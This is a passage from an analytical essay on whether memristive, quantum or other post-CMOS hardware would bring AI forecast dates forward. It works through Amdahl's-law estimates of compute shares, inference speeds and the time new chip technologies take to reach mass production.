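At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Astral Codex Ten reports, doubling the overall speed equals three and a half months of growth, and a tenfold gain equals just under a year. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra expected, a tenfold gain would have equalled 1.8 years. Faster progress in software has therefore made new hardware less important to these forecasts. A tenfold gain is also small compared with the range of Cotra's estimates of the computing required, which spans 13 orders of magnitude.

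### Inference hardware or training hardware

Better hardware for inference would probably help more than better hardware for training. Dean estimates how a leading developer divides its computing in 2026:

- training runs: 40%
- serving customers: 28%
- generating synthetic training data: 20%
- research experiments: 6%
- AI doing research: 4%
- monitoring: 2%

Serving, synthetic data, AI research and monitoring are all inference, and together they make up 54% of the total. Making these ten times faster would speed up the total 1.9-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for the same improvement in training. Dean also assigns 60% of the training share to post-training, in which a model largely learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is also inference. If it took up nearly all of post-training, inference would make up 78% of the total, and a tenfold improvement would speed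 up the total 3.4-fold.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens in May 2026 appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Inference also suits memristive arrays better than training does, because the weights can stay fixed for months and inference doesn't need precise gradients.

Post-training would reduce that advantage, because the model has to generate its next attempts with updated weights. At 17 minutes to rewrite 10^11 weights, the rewriting alone would take nearly 12 days for a thousand updates. Memristive hardware is therefore better suited to finished models than to models that are still being trained.

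How much memristor arrays would speed up a trained model depends on how many users share it. Dean describes a model with 10^13 weights running on an imagined inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The weights take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. If 440 copies of the model run together, their key-value caches take up another 11 terabytes. The chip has to read all 16 terabytes for every step, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second. If a memristor array stored the weights and computed with them in place, the chip would still have to read the 11 terabytes of caches, and each copy would run only about 1.5 times as fast.

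Dean also considers spreading the model over ten chips and running only ten copies, each at 1,350 tokens per second. The caches then take about 0.25 terabytes, and nearly all the data read from memory is weights. Avoiding those weight reads could make each copy up to 20 times faster, if the arithmetic and the links between chips kept up. Analog arrays would therefore be most valuable for small numbers of AIs that have to think very fast, such as agents working through a long chain of research steps. But at the density of IBM and Micron's flash macro, 10^13 weights would need about 30 wafers of logic and 30 of memory.

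CMOS hardware can already avoid slow memory. Dean lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a single wafer-sized processor with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, about a thousand times Rubin's. It costs $2 million to $3 million. Twelve of them could hold a trillion 4-bit weights, while the flash design would need about three pairs of wafers. An analog array could compete by being denser and cheaper, but CMOS can now also provide high speed for a single user.

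### Why quantum operations do not convert into FLOP

Converting QUOPS into FLOP would not put quantum computers on the same scale, because the two units count different things. A FLOP takes two numbers and returns one, while the gates that QUOPS counts return nothing until someone measures the qubits. A computer can also reach a higher total of FLOP by running for longer, but a QUOPS score is a limit on the size of one circuit. Helios cannot run a circuit of 10 million QUOPS by taking more time, because errors would ruin the state long before the end.

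Quantum gates can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate, because the number of operations a gate replaces depends on the task. Simulating a general circuit of 64 qubits by tracking every amplitude means updating about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers for each gate, so one gate could replace more than 10^19 FLOP. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers on an error-corrected quantum computer takes roughly 100 Toffoli gates, so in ordinary arithmetic a gate replaces about a hundredth of an operation. A machine that could factor RSA-2048 in five days, which takes about ten runs of the circuit, would complete about 16,000 Toffoli gates per second. That is enough for about 160 multiply-accumulates per second, compared with nearly 9 × 10^15 on Rubin.

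Proctor and colleagues convert a quantum algorithm's requirements into a benchmark score. They count the T gates the algorithm needs, work out how reliable each must be, and find the largest benchmark circuit that a machine with gates of that quality could run. By this method, calculating an energy level of the FeMoco cluster requires a score of 3.4 × 10^8 QUOPS, and a speed of 800 QUOPS per second to finish in five days. The best current machines reach or nearly reach that speed but fall short of the required score.

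Simulating FeMoco is an example of work a quantum computer might take over. In Dean's breakdown, it would belong with synthetic data, because the results of quantum simulations could help train models for chemistry or materials. The amount of data would be small, since at five days per energy level, one machine would need almost 14 years to compute a thousand. The results could still be valuable if no classical computer could produce them, but their value would be scientific, and a forecast in FLOP would not include it.

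If such simulations made up 1% of a developer's computing and a quantum computer did them instantly, the overall speed-up would be a factor of 1.01, which would bring a forecast date forward by about a day and a half. To bring it forward by a year at the current pace, the quantum computer would have to take over at least 91% of the work, even if it did that work instantly. That share would have to include most of the matrix products in training and inference, and no known quantum algorithm speeds those up for ordinary data once the time to load the data and read out the results is included.

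### From the laboratory to mass production

New chip technologies have usually taken a decade or more to reach mass production. Researchers built the first FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel, in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips with them in 2012. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips, took more than 30 years to go from the first experiments to high-volume use in 2019. Stacked flash memory was quicker, with Toshiba describing a design in 2007 and Samsung mass-producing its own version by 2013. All three improved products that already had large markets, while a memristive AI chip also needs new software and customers. Hewlett-Packard's memristive device dates from 2008, and 18 years later no memristive AI chip is widely used.

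AI could shorten such delays by doing the research. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which run better AI. The loop covers all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the maker of lithography machines. AI already contributes a good deal to some kinds of research. According to Epoch AI, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April. However, mathematicians can check proofs without a factory, unlike researchers developing new chips.

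In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI accepts that automating AI research could plausibly make AI much better very quickly. It is more doubtful that large numbers of highly capable AIs could then deliver radically new technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle. Other obstacles for memristive devices include the months a wafer takes to pass through a factory, the need to age devices to find out how they drift and wear, and the years it takes to build a new factory.

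Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a new device would take eight years to reach mass production: four of research and design, two of waiting for test wafers and reliability results, and two of building and equipping a factory. If AI did the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.4 years. Even instantaneous research and design would save less than five more months. AI could also cut the waiting time if its simulations were good enough to replace some rounds of test wafers, which is probably the best reason to expect a larger effect. Robots that built factories faster would also help.

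Even AI 2027 forecasts little gain from new hardware at first. By late 2027, AI research in the scenario runs 2,000 times faster than it would with humans alone. Yet Dean projects that AI-led chip design will raise the average new chip's performance per unit area from 2.2 to only 2.4 times the H100's. Dean reasons that further gains keep getting harder and that most of the automated research goes elsewhere. Hardware invented in the second half of 2027 comes into wide use only in 2028, which would still be very fast by historical standards.

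An AI able to take years off the development of a new device would already be the kind of system whose arrival date these forecasts estimate. Post-CMOS hardware developed with such an AI's help would come too late to bring that first system forward. It could still affect how far and how fast AI advances afterward, which is how Forethought uses it.

After mass production begins, a new device still has to gain share in a market that is growing about 2.5-fold a year. To go from 0.1% to 10% of new computing capacity in five years, its output would have to grow more than sixfold every year. The AI chip industry as a whole grew about that fast in 2023, when Nvidia already had a finished product, a contract manufacturer and more orders than it could fill.
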